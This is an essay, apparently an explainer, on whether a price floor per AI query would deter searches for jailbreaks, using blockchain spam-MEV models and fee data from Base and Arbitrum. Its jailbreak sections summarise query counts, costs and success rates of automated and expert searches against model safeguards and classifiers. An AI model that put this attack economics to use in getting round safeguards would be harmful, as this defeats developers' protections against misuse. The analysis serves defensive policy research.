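# Would a minimum price per query deter the search for AI jailbreaks?

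## What probing, rents and price floors are

A price floor on AI queries is a minimum amount that an AI service would charge for every request, whatever the demand. One argument for a floor comes from blockchains, the shared ledgers on which people trade cryptocurrencies. Where blockchain fees are very low, automated traders send huge numbers of transactions hoping that a few will make money, and several networks have raised their minimum fees to discourage this. People trying to get past an AI model's safeguards often work similarly, sending query after query until one succeeds. If a minimum price reduces speculative transactions, it might also reduce the search for ways around AI safeguards.

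In both settings, people send probes, which are queries or transactions sent on the chance that they succeed, though most fail. Software sends most probes, so an extra one takes almost no human effort, and its price may be the main limit on their number.

### How AI services charge

Programs reach an AI model through an API (application programming interface), which carries text to the model on a company's servers and returns the reply. The company charges by the token, a fragment of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) says the price per token is usually fixed, so a longer output costs the user more. Input and output have separate rates, and OpenAI adds the two charges together. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per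 million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50 for a rival model, with half off for jobs that can wait.

At the Fable rates, sending a 500-token question costs 0.4 cents. A full answer of 2,000 tokens adds 8 cents, but a two-sentence refusal of 50 tokens adds only 0.2 cents. The answered query therefore costs 8.4 cents, fourteen times as much as the refused one at 0.6 cents. (Models that reason at length before they reply use more output tokens in both cases.) Someone whose queries mostly fail pays the lower amount nearly every time.

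A refused probe can cost even less, depending on how it is refused. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen requests for dangerous content and can block one before the model has written anything. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as of September 2026 the company charges for the input tokens of a biology request blocked this way, but charges nothing for a blocked cybersecurity request. When the model writes the refusal itself, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classes it as a standard text response, which would be charged at the normal rates.

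Many people use chat products on a flat monthly subscription instead, so an extra message costs them nothing until they reach a usage limit. A charge per query would not apply to them unless the company changed the plan. API customers also face limits, but generous ones. OpenAI lets accounts on its lowest listed tier send GPT-6 Astra up to 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute.

### Jailbreaks and the length of a search

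A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its safeguards should block. The safeguards come in layers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers.

A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a harmful domain, such as biological weapons, so its finder can reuse it, whereas some jailbreaks work only once, on one question. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information, as opposed to getting a model to say something toxic once.

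Researchers set different thresholds for what counts as a successful jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's rankings, requires success on more than 75 percent of the test requests in at least one domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes defences at Anthropic, gives human testers eight target questions and accepts an answer that earns at least half the marks an unguarded model would get. The same jailbreak could pass one test and fail the other, so search costs under the two standards are not directly comparable. Reuse matters more to the economics than the exact threshold, because the finder pays for the search once and can then spread that cost over every later use or pass the jailbreak on to other people.

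Some automated searches take about a hundred thousand times as many queries as others. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 7.9 queries per success for its own method and 40 to 50 for an earlier one. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports 660,000 queries, costing $330, against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000, costing $210, against a classifier that screens input to OpenAI's GPT-5.

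Much of that gap exists because the searches had different goals. The average of 7.9 is the number of queries per harmful answer to a single request, while the two long searches produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers that companies had built specifically to stop them. Defences also vary in strength. Davies's team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another that came out six months later. Breaking a single model took about five hours for the biological requests that its developer had guarded most heavily, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

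Skill also affects how often a search succeeds. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known techniques, which combine into more than 100 million candidates, far too many to try. Of 1,000 candidates they tested at random on xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 composed by experts. They deliberately excluded searches that adapt to the model's replies. Published counts are also noisy because researchers usually test each method under its own query budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a method is more efficient or was allowed more queries.

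Suppose a jailbreak is worth *V* to the attacker, each query has the same independent chance *p* of finding it, and each query costs *c*. The search then takes 1/*p* queries and costs *c*/*p* on average. The break-even price is the price per query at which this cost equals the value of the jailbreak, which is *c* = *pV*. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 and a jailbreak worth $5,000, the break-even price is 50 cents. At 0.6 cents, the price of the refused query above, the search would cost about $60, so the attacker would still have a strong incentive to search.

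A defender can raise *c*/*p* by lowering *p* with better safeguards or by raising *c* with a price floor. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that defenders should aim to make attacks require more computation than realistic attackers can manage, instead of seeking perfect robustness. Its "cost floor" is measured in computation, so a more robust model can create one without any change in prices. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025), a game-theoretic study, gives a reason to consider price as well, since an attack with a tiny chance of success can stay attractive when another try costs almost nothing.

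### Gas, minimum gas prices and spam MEV

On a blockchain, a network of computers processes every transaction, and gas is the unit that measures this computing work. The sender pays a fee equal to the gas used, or on some networks the gas reserved, multiplied by the gas price. The gas price rises when many people want to transact at once and falls towards zero when the network has spare capacity, even though the computers still have to do the work. A minimum gas price is a price floor that keeps it from falling that far. On networks with plenty of spare capacity, people usually pay this minimum.

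MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit traders can make by getting their transactions into the right place in the order. Suppose a large purchase pushes a coin up to $1.02 on one exchange while another still sells it at $1.00. Whoever first buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one collects the difference. On Ethereum, a large and relatively slow blockchain, a bot typically finds such a gap first and then sends one precise transaction to exploit it. Faster and cheaper networks can process a new batch of transactions in less than a second, often with no public list of those still waiting. Bots there have little time or information, but a failed transaction costs them very little, so they send transactions without knowing whether a gap exists. Each transaction checks for a gap when it executes and trades only if it finds one.

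In *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) call these floods of speculative transactions spam MEV. On Base and Optimism, two networks that run on top of Ethereum, spam MEV used over half of all gas in early 2025 but brought in less than a quarter of the fees. Only 6 to 12 percent of the probes led to a trade.

The price gap is a rival prize, because the first bot to close it leaves nothing for the rest. Two attackers, however, can find and use the same jailbreak.

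### Rent and how competition uses it up

In economics, rent is the value of a prize to its winner minus the cost of getting it. A bot that pays $5 in fees to collect $100 earns a rent of $95. A lottery is a simple example of how competition reduces rent.

Suppose an organiser sells tickets for $1 each and draws one to win $100. If ten people buy one ticket each, every ticket has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so it is worth $10. Because a ticket is worth more than it costs, the ten will want more, and outsiders will want to join them. Once the organiser has sold 50 tickets, each is worth $2, so people keep buying. At 100 tickets, each is worth exactly what it costs, and buying stops. The players have then spent $100 in total on a $100 prize, and on average a ticket gains its buyer nothing. This is rent dissipation, in which competitors together spend as much to win a prize as the prize is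 worth.

The result depends on free entry: anyone can join at no fixed cost, so people keep entering until expected profit is zero. If the original ten could keep everyone else out, and each acted in their own interest, they would stop at nine tickets apiece, because each further ticket would lower the odds of the tickets its buyer already held. They would spend a total of $90 and each keep an expected profit of $1.

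If anyone can enter again and the ticket price doubles to $2, buying stops at 50 tickets, half as many as before. The players still spend $100 in total, their expected profit is still zero, and somebody still wins. The prize would go unclaimed only if a ticket cost more than $100. Wang and colleagues likewise assume free entry for spam bots, with some adjustments for the order in which transactions run.

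### Three things that "deter" can mean

A higher price could deter attackers in the sense that they send fewer queries, make less profit, or find fewer jailbreaks. It can easily have one of these effects without the others. In the lottery, doubling the price halved the number of tickets, but the players' expected profit stayed the same and somebody still won.

A higher price affects the lone attacker from the earlier example differently. This attacker has a 1-in-10,000 chance per query of finding a jailbreak worth $5,000. Raising the price from 0.6 cents to 10 cents per query increases the average cost of the search from $60 to $1,000 and cuts expected profit from $4,940 to $4,000. The attacker still searches until the jailbreak turns up, which still takes 10,000 queries on average, so the higher price only reduces profit. Above 50 cents, the expected cost exceeds the jailbreak's value, so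 the attacker gives up and doesn't find it. An attacker might also respond to a higher price by thinking more about each query, and so find the same jailbreak with fewer queries.

A blockchain operator benefits mainly from receiving fewer probes, because failed transactions use up computing power and space that other customers want. For an AI company, a failed query usually uses only a little computing time, for which the company often collects a fee, and the serious harm comes from queries that succeed. A price floor can therefore reduce queries and save some computing time without reducing the number of jailbreaks attackers find, so each of the three meanings needs its own test.

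### Who has proposed this for AI services

The closest proposal is *Risk Tokens*, which Michael Dempsey of the investment firm Compound published in his newsletter, *On My Mind*, in June 2025. It takes Ethereum's gas fees as one of its models and cites the spam that troubled Solana, another blockchain, when transactions there were too cheap. Dempsey would have AI companies classify queries by risk and charge steeply rising prices for the risky ones, including series of attempts that are repeatedly refused. He estimates that a successful jailbreak often takes 50 to 500 attempts and costs single-digit dollars, and that his scheme could raise the cost to hundreds or thousands. This is a surcharge rather than a price floor, because it raises the price only of queries that a classifier flags as risky.

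A similar, older idea addresses model copying, in which a rival records a model's answers in bulk and trains an imitation on them. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed making users complete a computational puzzle before they can read each reply. They adjusted the difficulty for each query, and report that attackers needed up to 100 times as much computation, while regular users needed at most twice as much.

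Anthropic's charge for some blocked requests is the closest measure in use. The company says the charge is meant "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", and applies it only in subject areas where its classifiers rarely block innocent requests.

None of the three relies on the free-entry argument about spam, and nobody seems to have used that argument to make a published case for a uniform price floor on AI queries. Applying the blockchain result to AI services is therefore an analogy, and it holds only to the extent that people who search for jailbreaks behave like spam bots. One reason they may not is that the prizes differ. A bot's chance of profit shrinks with each competitor that joins the race, but it is unclear whether an attacker's does.

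## How a minimum price sets the amount of blockchain spam

Spam bots keep sending probes until the cost of one more equals its expected earnings. Wang and colleagues used this condition to derive a formula for the number of probes in a block, the batch of transactions that a network processes together. According to the formula, a higher minimum price sharply reduces the number of probes. It does much less to stop bots from taking the prize, and it leaves their expected profit at zero, the level competition had already driven it to.

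### What one probe can expect to earn

Suppose an honest user's trade opens a price gap worth *r*, and the same block contains *S* probes looking for one. The first probe to run after the trade takes the whole gap, and the others fail.

Wang and colleagues start with transactions in random order, because on fast networks a bot can often get an early place in the block without paying extra. With three probes, the trade is equally likely to fall in any of four places: before all of them, after the first, after the second, or after the last. A bot takes the gap if at least one probe comes after the trade, which happens in the first three cases. Three probes therefore succeed three times in four, and *S* probes succeed with probability *S*/(*S* + 1).

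No probe has a better position than another, so each can expect to win the same amount, *r*/(*S* + 1). If three probes compete for a gap worth $100, each can expect $25. The other $25 is the average loss from gaps that nobody takes. If a block contains several gaps and taking one leaves the others unchanged, the same formula holds, with *r* as their total value.

Ordering equally priced transactions at random encourages bots to send them in bulk. *Transaction ordering*, a note on how Ethereum software might arrange transactions, compares this to a lottery in which each transaction is a ticket and everyone wants as many tickets as possible. Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, used to order transactions this way.

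### Why entry stops

A probe costs *s* × *g*, where *s* is the gas it reserves and *g* is the gas price. In this model the bot pays the full amount whether or not the probe wins. The expected profit from one probe is therefore

*r*/(*S* + 1) − *s* × *g*.

With free entry, bots send more probes until this reaches zero. If the block has room to spare, *g* is simply the price floor, and the number of probes is

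*S* = *r*/(*s* × *g*) − 1.

With a $100 gap and probes that cost $1 each, 99 probes enter and take the gap 99 percent of the time. At $2 a probe, 49 enter and take it 98 percent of the time. Doubling the price removes about half the probes, but the bots miss only one more gap in every hundred. Even at $20, when only four probes enter, they take the gap 80 percent of the time.

This is because a small number of probes already covers most of the places where the gap might appear. Substituting the equilibrium number of probes into the success rate, *S*/(*S* + 1), gives 1 − (*s* × *g*)/*r*, so the share of gaps that bots miss equals the cost of one probe divided by the value of the gap. Bots would miss half the gaps only if a single probe cost half as much as the gap is worth.

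As in the lottery, expected profit is zero at every price at which the bots take part. At $1 a probe they spend $99 to win $99 on average, and at $2 they spend $98 to win $98. A minimum price stops them entirely only when one probe costs at least as much as the prize.

### Full blocks and blocks without spam

All of this assumes that the block has spare room, so everyone pays the minimum price. Wang and colleagues also describe cases in which no bot enters, because a single probe would cost more than all the gaps in the block are worth. This can happen when the minimum price is high, or when the block is so small that honest users bid up the gas price among themselves.

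In the other case, the block is full but gas is still cheap enough for some probes to be worth sending. Bots and honest users compete for the same space, which pushes the price above the floor and drives some honest users away. Bots again enter until their expected profit is zero. Raising the floor slightly has no effect, because everyone already pays more than the new minimum.

### A worked example

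Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with round numbers. Honest users would buy 1,200 units of gas per block if gas were free, and they buy 6 units fewer for each unit added to its price. Every probe reserves 20 units of gas. Honest trades create the gaps in a block, so the gaps' total value is proportional to the amount of gas honest users buy. It would be 6,000 if they bought the full 1,200 units.

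At a floor of 20, honest users buy 1,080 units, the gaps are worth 5,400, and each probe costs 400. The expected earnings per probe are 2,700 with one probe in the block, 900 with five, and about 415 with twelve. A thirteenth would lower this to about 386, which is less than a probe costs, so nobody sends it. The model allows fractional probes, so the exact break-even point is 12.5.

The table gives the results at higher floors, assuming a block large enough for everyone who is willing to pay.

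| Price floor | Honest gas | Value of gaps | Cost of one probe | Probes | Share of value taken | Bots' total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,080 | 5,400 | 400 | 12.5 | 93% | 5,000 |
| 40 | 960 | 4,800 | 800 | 5 | 83% | 4,000 |
| 80 | 720 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 1.25 | 56% | 2,000 |
| 120 | 480 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Raising the minimum price from 20 to 40 removes 60 percent of the probes, but the bots' success rate falls only from 93 to 83 percent. In every row of the table, the bots' fees equal the value they take, so they break even.

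Spam falls partly because the price gaps that spammers compete for shrink when honest users leave. If the gaps had stayed at 5,400, a floor of 40 would have left 5.75 probes instead of 5, and spam would have continued until the floor reached 270 instead of the 120 in the table. The value of a jailbreak has no obvious link to the number of honest customers an AI service has, so a price floor there could probably deter the search only by making it more expensive.

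With the same numbers but a block of only 1,000 units, the block would be full and the gas price without spam would be about 33. Around four probes would enter and push the price up to about 47, leaving honest users 921 units instead of 1,000. Raising the floor from 20 to 40 would change nothing in this case. In a block of 480 units or fewer, honest users alone would bid the price up to at least 120, and no bot would enter.

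The zero-profit result does not depend on random order. In an extension of the model, Wang and colleagues split the block into an early part and a cheaper late part, and bots enter each part until no profit is left there. The total number of probes falls if enough honest users compete for the early places, because bots then have to pay more to get ahead of them.

### What it costs to stop spam completely

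Raising the minimum price from 20 to 40 cuts spam by 150 units of gas and honest use by 120. Removing the last 100 units of spam requires a minimum price of 120, which cuts honest use by another 480 units. As the minimum rises from 20 to 120, honest users lose about 80 percent of their surplus, which is the value they get from their transactions minus the fees they pay.

For this reason Wang and colleagues suggest lowering the floor as long as honest users account for a large enough share of the extra gas used, rather than stopping spam altogether. A designer who wants that share to be at least half would set the floor in this example at about 32. Seven probes would still enter, and they would take 87 percent of the value on offer. A blockchain operator may find that acceptable, but someone who wanted to keep the prize from the bots would need a much higher floor.

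Spam also grows with the network. Suppose honest demand and the value of the gaps increase at the same rate, and the operator enlarges the blocks to match. The floor then controls the ratio of spam to honest use, however large the network becomes. Spam settles at about one unit of gas for every four units of honest use at a floor of 20, and about one for every eight at a floor of 40.

### A race in which two bots are enough

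The zero-profit result in this model depends on free entry. If only two bots could take part in the example with a floor of 20, each would hold back, as the ten lottery players did when nobody else could join. Together they would send between six and seven probes instead of 12.5, and each would keep an expected profit of about 1,000. They would still take 87 percent of the value.

It is therefore important to know how many competitors there are and why. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, considered earlier models of contests for a monopoly incomplete because they fixed the number of bidders in advance instead of explaining what determines it. In those models, total spending was sometimes below the value of the monopoly and sometimes above it.

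*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) also derives zero profit, but from a different model, with a fixed number of bots that can be as low as two. The game takes place between two updates of the network's public record. An opportunity worth *V* appears at a random moment, but nobody can see it until the interval ends. Each bot may send any number of probes at any time, at a cost of *c* each. The network runs transactions in order of arrival, so the first probe to arrive after the opportunity appears wins it. If none arrives before the interval ends, someone outside the game takes the opportunity.

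Ordering transactions by arrival can reduce bulk sending when the target is visible, because each sender then needs only one transaction to aim at a given place in the block. *Transaction ordering* lists this as an advantage. In the timing game the bots can't see the target, so they pay for several transactions, timed to different guesses about when it will appear.

The longer a bot waits, the more likely its probe is to come after the opportunity has appeared, but if it waits too long, a rival may take it first. A bot also can't follow a fixed schedule, because a rival that knew the schedule could get in just ahead of each probe. The bots therefore have to time their probes partly at random.

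In the simplest case, two bots compete for a prize of $1, each probe costs 50 cents, and the opportunity is equally likely to appear at any moment in an interval. Neither bot sends a probe in the first half of the interval, because a probe sent then would win less than half the time even without a rival. In the second half, each bot has a 69 percent chance of sending a single probe, at a random moment. Together the bots send 1.4 probes on average and spend 69 cents. One of them wins the dollar 69 percent of the time, so on average they break even.

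When probes are cheaper, each bot sends several. It picks the time of the first at random, and a fixed rule then sets the times of the rest. The rule always spaces them apart, because a second probe sent right after the first would have almost no chance of catching anything new.

Mazorra and colleagues prove that this game has a single symmetric equilibrium, meaning only one strategy that all the bots can share without any of them gaining by switching. Each bot's expected profit is zero, and the expected total number of probes lies between *V*/*c* − 1 and *V*/*c*, where *V* is the value of the prize and *c* is the cost of a probe. If a probe costs 5 percent of the prize, the bots send between 19 and 20 probes in total on average, whether there are two bots or forty. In their computations, the total falls slightly as more bots join.

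The online summary of *Timing Games* contrasts this with a Tullock contest, the economists' name for a lottery like the one described earlier, where a small closed group keeps some of the prize. Buying an extra ticket makes a player's earlier tickets worth less, but sending an extra probe doesn't make the bot's earlier probes worth less. In the timing game's equilibrium, a rival's probe always lands between two successive probes from the same bot. By the time the bot's second probe arrives, the rival has already taken anything that appeared before the first, so the second takes nothing away from the first and the bot has no reason to hold back.

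### Why the two models agree

Wang and colleagues note that their formula gives the lower end of the range in the timing game, although the two groups derived their results independently. In the example with a floor of 20, the prize is worth 13.5 times the cost of a probe. Random order results in 12.5 probes, and the timing game results in 12.5 to 13.5.

The two models agree because zero profit has the same two consequences whether the order is random or depends on timing. The first is that the chance of a miss is *c*/*V*. In the timing game, a probe sent at the last moment wins whenever all the rival probes have missed. It would make a profit if that happened more often than *c*/*V* and lose money if it happened less often, so in equilibrium the rivals all miss with a probability of exactly *c*/*V*. In the random-order model, the chance that all *S* probes miss is 1/(*S* + 1), which is also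 the share of the prize that each probe can expect. Zero profit makes this share worth exactly the cost of a probe, so it also equals *c*/*V*.

The bots' total fees must also equal what they expect to win. If they miss with probability *c*/*V*, they win *V* − *c* on average. Each probe costs *c*, so they send *V*/*c* − 1 probes.

With only a few bots, the timing game gives a slightly higher number. Zero profit fixes the chance that all of one bot's rivals miss the opportunity, but that bot's own probes may still catch it, so the chance that every bot misses is slightly lower. The difference disappears as the number of bots grows, because each bot's probes matter less.

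This agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on random order or on an unlimited supply of new bots. It is little evidence for the assumptions both models share, which are that only one bot can take the prize and that the bots are equals with the same costs. *Timing Games* leaves unequal bots as an open problem, but predicts that a bot for which the prize is worth more could keep some profit.

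The summary also says that a higher fee reduces spam but prices out users whose transactions are worth little, and charges everyone for a problem that may involve only a few programs on the network. It suggests raising fees only for transactions that use the programs bots probe most. Dempsey's surcharge on risky AI queries is similarly selective.

### Bots that search before they pay

In both models, bots can look for a gap only by paying for a probe. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) adds targeted bots, which, like those on Ethereum, look for a gap on their own computers before they send anything. Probing bots can consider a wider range of trades, because their transactions read the latest prices as they run. Bots of either kind can enter freely, and any kind that stays in the market earns zero expected profit.

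Probing bots usually spend more on fees per success than targeted bots, because they make more attempts and use more gas on each. A higher floor therefore tends to raise their costs by a larger proportion, which shifts the competition towards targeted bots. If it raised both kinds' costs by the same proportion, there would be fewer bots but the mix would stay the same. Some of the drop in spam can thus come from bots doing more of their searching before they pay, while someone still captures the gaps.

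Wu and Öz argue that the floor removes probing bots whose finds are worth too little to pay for all their failed attempts. A bot that fails very often can still survive if its occasional successes are large enough. As the floor rises, the probing that remains tends to be for the most valuable prizes.

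## What happened when blockchains raised their minimum prices

Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it four times over the next eleven weeks. Spam's share of the network's gas fell from 27 percent to about 10 percent. Arbitrum, another network that runs on top of Ethereum, doubled its minimum in January 2026, and its spam fell by 23 percent over the following three months. Both falls were much smaller than the formula for *S* predicts. The data provide less evidence about whether spam bots earn zero profit, as the formula assumes.

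### How researchers count spam

A failed probe looks like an ordinary transaction that did nothing, so researchers have to identify spam by its behaviour. *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, an analysis by the MEV research company Flashbots, counts a transaction as spam if it queries exchanges for prices at least four times and moves no tokens.

Wang and colleagues classified whole programs instead of single transactions. For each month from January 2024 to June 2026, they looked for programs that repeatedly checked exchanges or loan prices but moved tokens in fewer than half of their transactions. They counted all the gas these programs used as spam, including gas used for the occasional successful trade. When they checked transactions from the 20 largest programs on each network, most of the transactions had moved no tokens, as expected. They kept only the 100 largest programs of each type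 per month, so they probably missed some small bots.

Counting only transactions that end in an error would miss nearly all spam. Wu and Öz found 986 million failed attempts on Base between June 2025 and February 2026, and 96 percent of them ended without an error when there was nothing to trade.

### More capacity brought more spam

Before Base had a price floor, it repeatedly raised its gas target, the amount of gas per block above which the price starts to rise. Wang and colleagues found that a 1 percent higher target was associated with 1.64 percent more gas used by spam. At that rate, doubling the target would roughly triple the gas used by spam. Flashbots reports that Base added 11 million gas a second of throughput between November 2024 and February 2025, and that spam bots used almost all of it. Base said that its target was higher than ordinary traffic needed and that this was increasing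 spam.

The 1.64 figure is a correlation from a period in which Base's ordinary traffic also grew, so the extra capacity may not have caused all of the extra spam. June 2025 offers a more direct comparison, because Base then lowered its target from 70 million to 50 million gas per block. Over the next 30 days, spam fell by 34 percent and other traffic by 24 percent. Based on the correlation, spam should have fallen by about 42 percent.

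Spam also increased when prices fell. In March 2024 an Ethereum upgrade cut fees to less than a cent on the networks that run on top of it. The share of transactions that failed on these networks then rose from about 5 percent to over 10 percent, according to *First-Spammed, First-Served* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025). On Ethereum itself the rate is about 1 percent.

### Five increases on Base

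Gas prices are in gwei, billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. With ether at $3,500, even Base's highest floor, 0.005 gwei, makes a simple payment cost at least about 0.04 cents. One failed price check that Flashbots examined used 2.6 million gas, which would cost about 4.6 cents at the same floor.

The table combines dates from Base's *Configuration Changelog* with measurements by Wang and colleagues. The predictions come from the formula, assuming that bots pay exactly the floor and that the price gaps they compete for keep the same value.

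| Date | New floor (gwei) | Predicted change in spam | Actual change in spam | Change in other traffic | Spam's share of gas afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | 0.0002 | no earlier floor | −40% | +9% | 16.8% |
| 18 December 2025 | 0.0005 | −60% | −55% | +19% | 9.8% |
| 22 January 2026 | 0.001 | −50% | +104% | −6% | 11.6% |
| 2 February 2026 | 0.002 | −50% | +48% | −6% | 14.5% |
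| 19 February 2026 | 0.005 | −60% | −20% | −3% | 9.9% |

For each increase, Wang and colleagues compared the period until the next increase with an equally long period just before. For the second increase, the earlier period includes 23 days without any minimum price, so the 55 percent fall double-counts part of the first increase's effect.

Nearly all of the lasting decline came with the first two increases. The last three raised the minimum price tenfold, but spam's share of gas stayed just under 10 percent. According to the formula, it should have fallen to about 1 percent.

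Other traffic grew after the first two increases and fell only slightly after the rest. There is little sign that the minimum price drove honest users away, probably because it added little to the cost of an ordinary transaction.

Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices created more opportunities for bots around the third and fourth increases, and Wu and Öz also report a burst of opportunities in late January. The formula fits only if the total value of the gaps quadrupled around the third increase and tripled around the fourth. Opportunities can change quickly. When two new tokens launched in September 2025, the number of probing bots active each week rose from 30–50 to 220, then fell to 62 two weeks later.

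The second increase may look more effective than it was, because trading across the market shrank in late December. However, The Cryptonomist (2025) reported that the same update would raise Base's gas target from 60 million to 62.5 million, which would tend to increase spam slightly.

Spam's share rose briefly to about 21 percent in early February, but from March to June 2026 it was mostly below 10 percent. Base hasn't changed the floor since February, although it writes in its documentation that it may do so as it gathers data. There appear to be no published measurements of spam after June 2026. Newer figures would also be harder to compare with these, because in November Base switched from a block every two seconds to one every 200 milliseconds.

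### A smaller fall on Arbitrum

Arbitrum doubled its floor from 0.01 to 0.02 gwei on 9 January 2026. Wang and colleagues found that spam fell by 23 percent and other traffic by 16 percent between the 90 days before the change and the 90 days after. Spam's share of gas fell from 21.5 to 20 percent. If bots had paid exactly the floor and the gaps had kept their value, spam should have fallen by about half.

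If a shrinking market would have reduced spam by the same 16 percent anyway, the floor accounts for only about an 8 percent fall. But the floor may have reduced the other traffic too. Entropy Advisors, a firm that works with Arbitrum's governing body, estimates that bots make 80 to 90 percent of the network's transactions, and many of those transactions don't count as spam in this data. A comparison with a similar network that kept its floor unchanged might have separated the floor's effect from the market's, but Wang and colleagues had no such control group.

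Bots also often paid more than the minimum, because Arbitrum's price rises when the network is busy. In the discussion of Offchain Labs' *AIP*, the proposal that led to the doubling, Entropy Advisors reported that Arbitrum collected about $6.7 million in transaction fees over 90 days in 2025. Only $1.8 million of that, or 27 percent, came from the minimum price. If bots paid in the same proportions, doubling the minimum would have raised their costs by 27 percent, and the formula would predict a 21 percent fall in spam.

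That is close to the actual fall, but the match may be a coincidence. Much of the extra revenue came from short periods of heavy demand, so a bot that probed all day probably paid the minimum most of the time. The proposal also aimed to shrink these price spikes and to raise the gas target from 7 million to 10 million gas a second. Both changes would make probing cheaper at busy times. Offchain Labs warned that the extra capacity could bring more spam.

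The formula may also fit Arbitrum's bots less well than Base's. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) studied bots that look for price gaps between exchanges. On Arbitrum, 53 percent of the bots' transactions that reached an exchange led to a trade, compared with 6 percent on Base. A bot that succeeds half the time spends much less on failures than one that rarely succeeds, so a higher minimum price takes a smaller part of its earnings.

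A few operators can also change the totals. Three short-lived programs produced 45 percent of Arbitrum's spam in February 2026, and one operator probably ran two of them. Spam rose above its earlier level while the three programs were active and fell again after they stopped. Someone whose data ended in February could have concluded that the higher floor had no lasting effect.

### Which bots stopped

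As Wu and Öz's model predicts, the bots most likely to stop on Base were those that made many attempts for each small success. Among the probing bots that kept running, trading volume per attempt rose from $0.36 to $0.87 around the first increase in the minimum price and from $0.46 to $1.31 around the last. These bots were either making fewer hopeless attempts or finding larger trades.

Most of the search for price gaps continued in some form. Base had 42 active probing bots in the last week of November 2025 and 35 in the last week of February 2026. Their share of all bots trading on price gaps fell from 22 to 8 percent, while the share of targeted bots, which search before they pay, grew to 71 percent. There is good evidence that the minimum price reduced probing, but neither Wu and Öz nor Wang and colleagues measured how many gaps went untaken, so there is no evidence that bots took fewer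 of them.

### Whether the bots make a profit

In one of Flashbots' examples, a bot on Base gained $0.12 from a trade and paid $0.02 in fees for that transaction. This seems to contradict the assumption of zero profit, but it leaves out any fees for failed attempts, and the bot makes about 350 of those for every success. If each failed attempt also cost $0.02, the bot would spend $7 on them for a gain of $0.12.

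Failed attempts usually cost less than that, since spam accounts for a much smaller share of Base's fees than of its gas. Flashbots doesn't give the total cost of the bot's failures, so we can't tell from this example whether the bot made or lost money.

It does show how little a bot like this could afford to pay. The bot uses about 132 million gas per success. With ether at $3,500, a gain of 12 cents would cover that only if the gas price stayed below 0.0003 gwei. At Base's current floor, that much gas would cost $2.31. The bot's other trades may have been larger.

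Wu and Öz did include failures in their costs. Between June 2025 and February 2026, probing bots paid an average of 0.000253 ether per success, or about 89 cents at the same ether price. But Wu and Öz compared these costs with the size of the trades rather than the profit on them, so their comparison doesn't test the zero-profit assumption either.

Bot operators often switch between programs but collect their earnings at one address. Flashbots also grouped the programs by these addresses and found that two operators sent over 80 percent of Base's spam. Flashbots takes this as a sign that newcomers face significant barriers and that the market isn't truly competitive.

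Two operators could still compete away the whole profit, as in Mazorra and colleagues' timing game, where the total number of probes hardly depends on the number of bots. Something similar happened on Base in July 2025, when the network began confirming transactions every 200 milliseconds. Wu and Öz counted 782 probing bots in the four weeks before the change and 157 in the four weeks after, yet the bots' total spam rose by 3 percent because those that remained, and the new ones that joined them, sent far more probes each.

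The token launches of September 2025 suggest that entry is easy but that success rates vary widely between bots. Of the 504 probing bots active over those four weeks, 464 appeared for the first time and were gone by the end. These newcomers failed about 570 times for every success. The other 40 bots failed about 100 times per success, and together they made more than twice as many successful trades as the newcomers. If newcomers keep joining until they break even, the experienced bots could still make a profit because they need far fewer attempts per success.

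## Why competition may not remove the profit from a jailbreak

If spam bots only break even, a higher price per probe forces some probing to stop, but an attacker who expects a large profit can pay the higher price and keep searching. How well a price floor would deter jailbreak search therefore depends on whether competition removes the profit from a jailbreak, as it is supposed to do for spam.

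Profit falls to zero in the model by Wang and colleagues under five assumptions: only one bot can take each prize, new prizes keep appearing, the bots are equally able, joining costs nothing, and bots care only about expected profit. These assumptions hold fairly well when people race to claim a bounty, but badly when attackers want a jailbreak for their own use. To see the difference, suppose a jailbreak is worth $50,000, each query has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding it, and a query costs 10 cents.

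### A race for a single bounty

Some AI companies pay outside testers to find jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its top reward for the "first true universal jailbreak" to get past the safeguards on all five test questions. The rules did not guarantee any reward to a second tester with an equally good jailbreak, which makes the top reward a rival prize, like a price gap on a blockchain.

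Suppose many testers compete for a $50,000 bounty, and each commits to a number of queries without knowing how the others are doing. If they send *Q* queries in total, the chance that at least one succeeds is very close to 1 − e^(−*pQ*). With free entry, they add queries until their total fees equal the amount they can expect to win:

*V*(1 − e^(−*pQ*)) = *cQ*.

At 10 cents a query, testers send about 500,000 queries and spend the whole $50,000 on fees. Nearly all of these queries are redundant, because the first 50,000 would find a jailbreak 99 percent of the time. Testers send the other 450,000 because each query still has a chance of winning.

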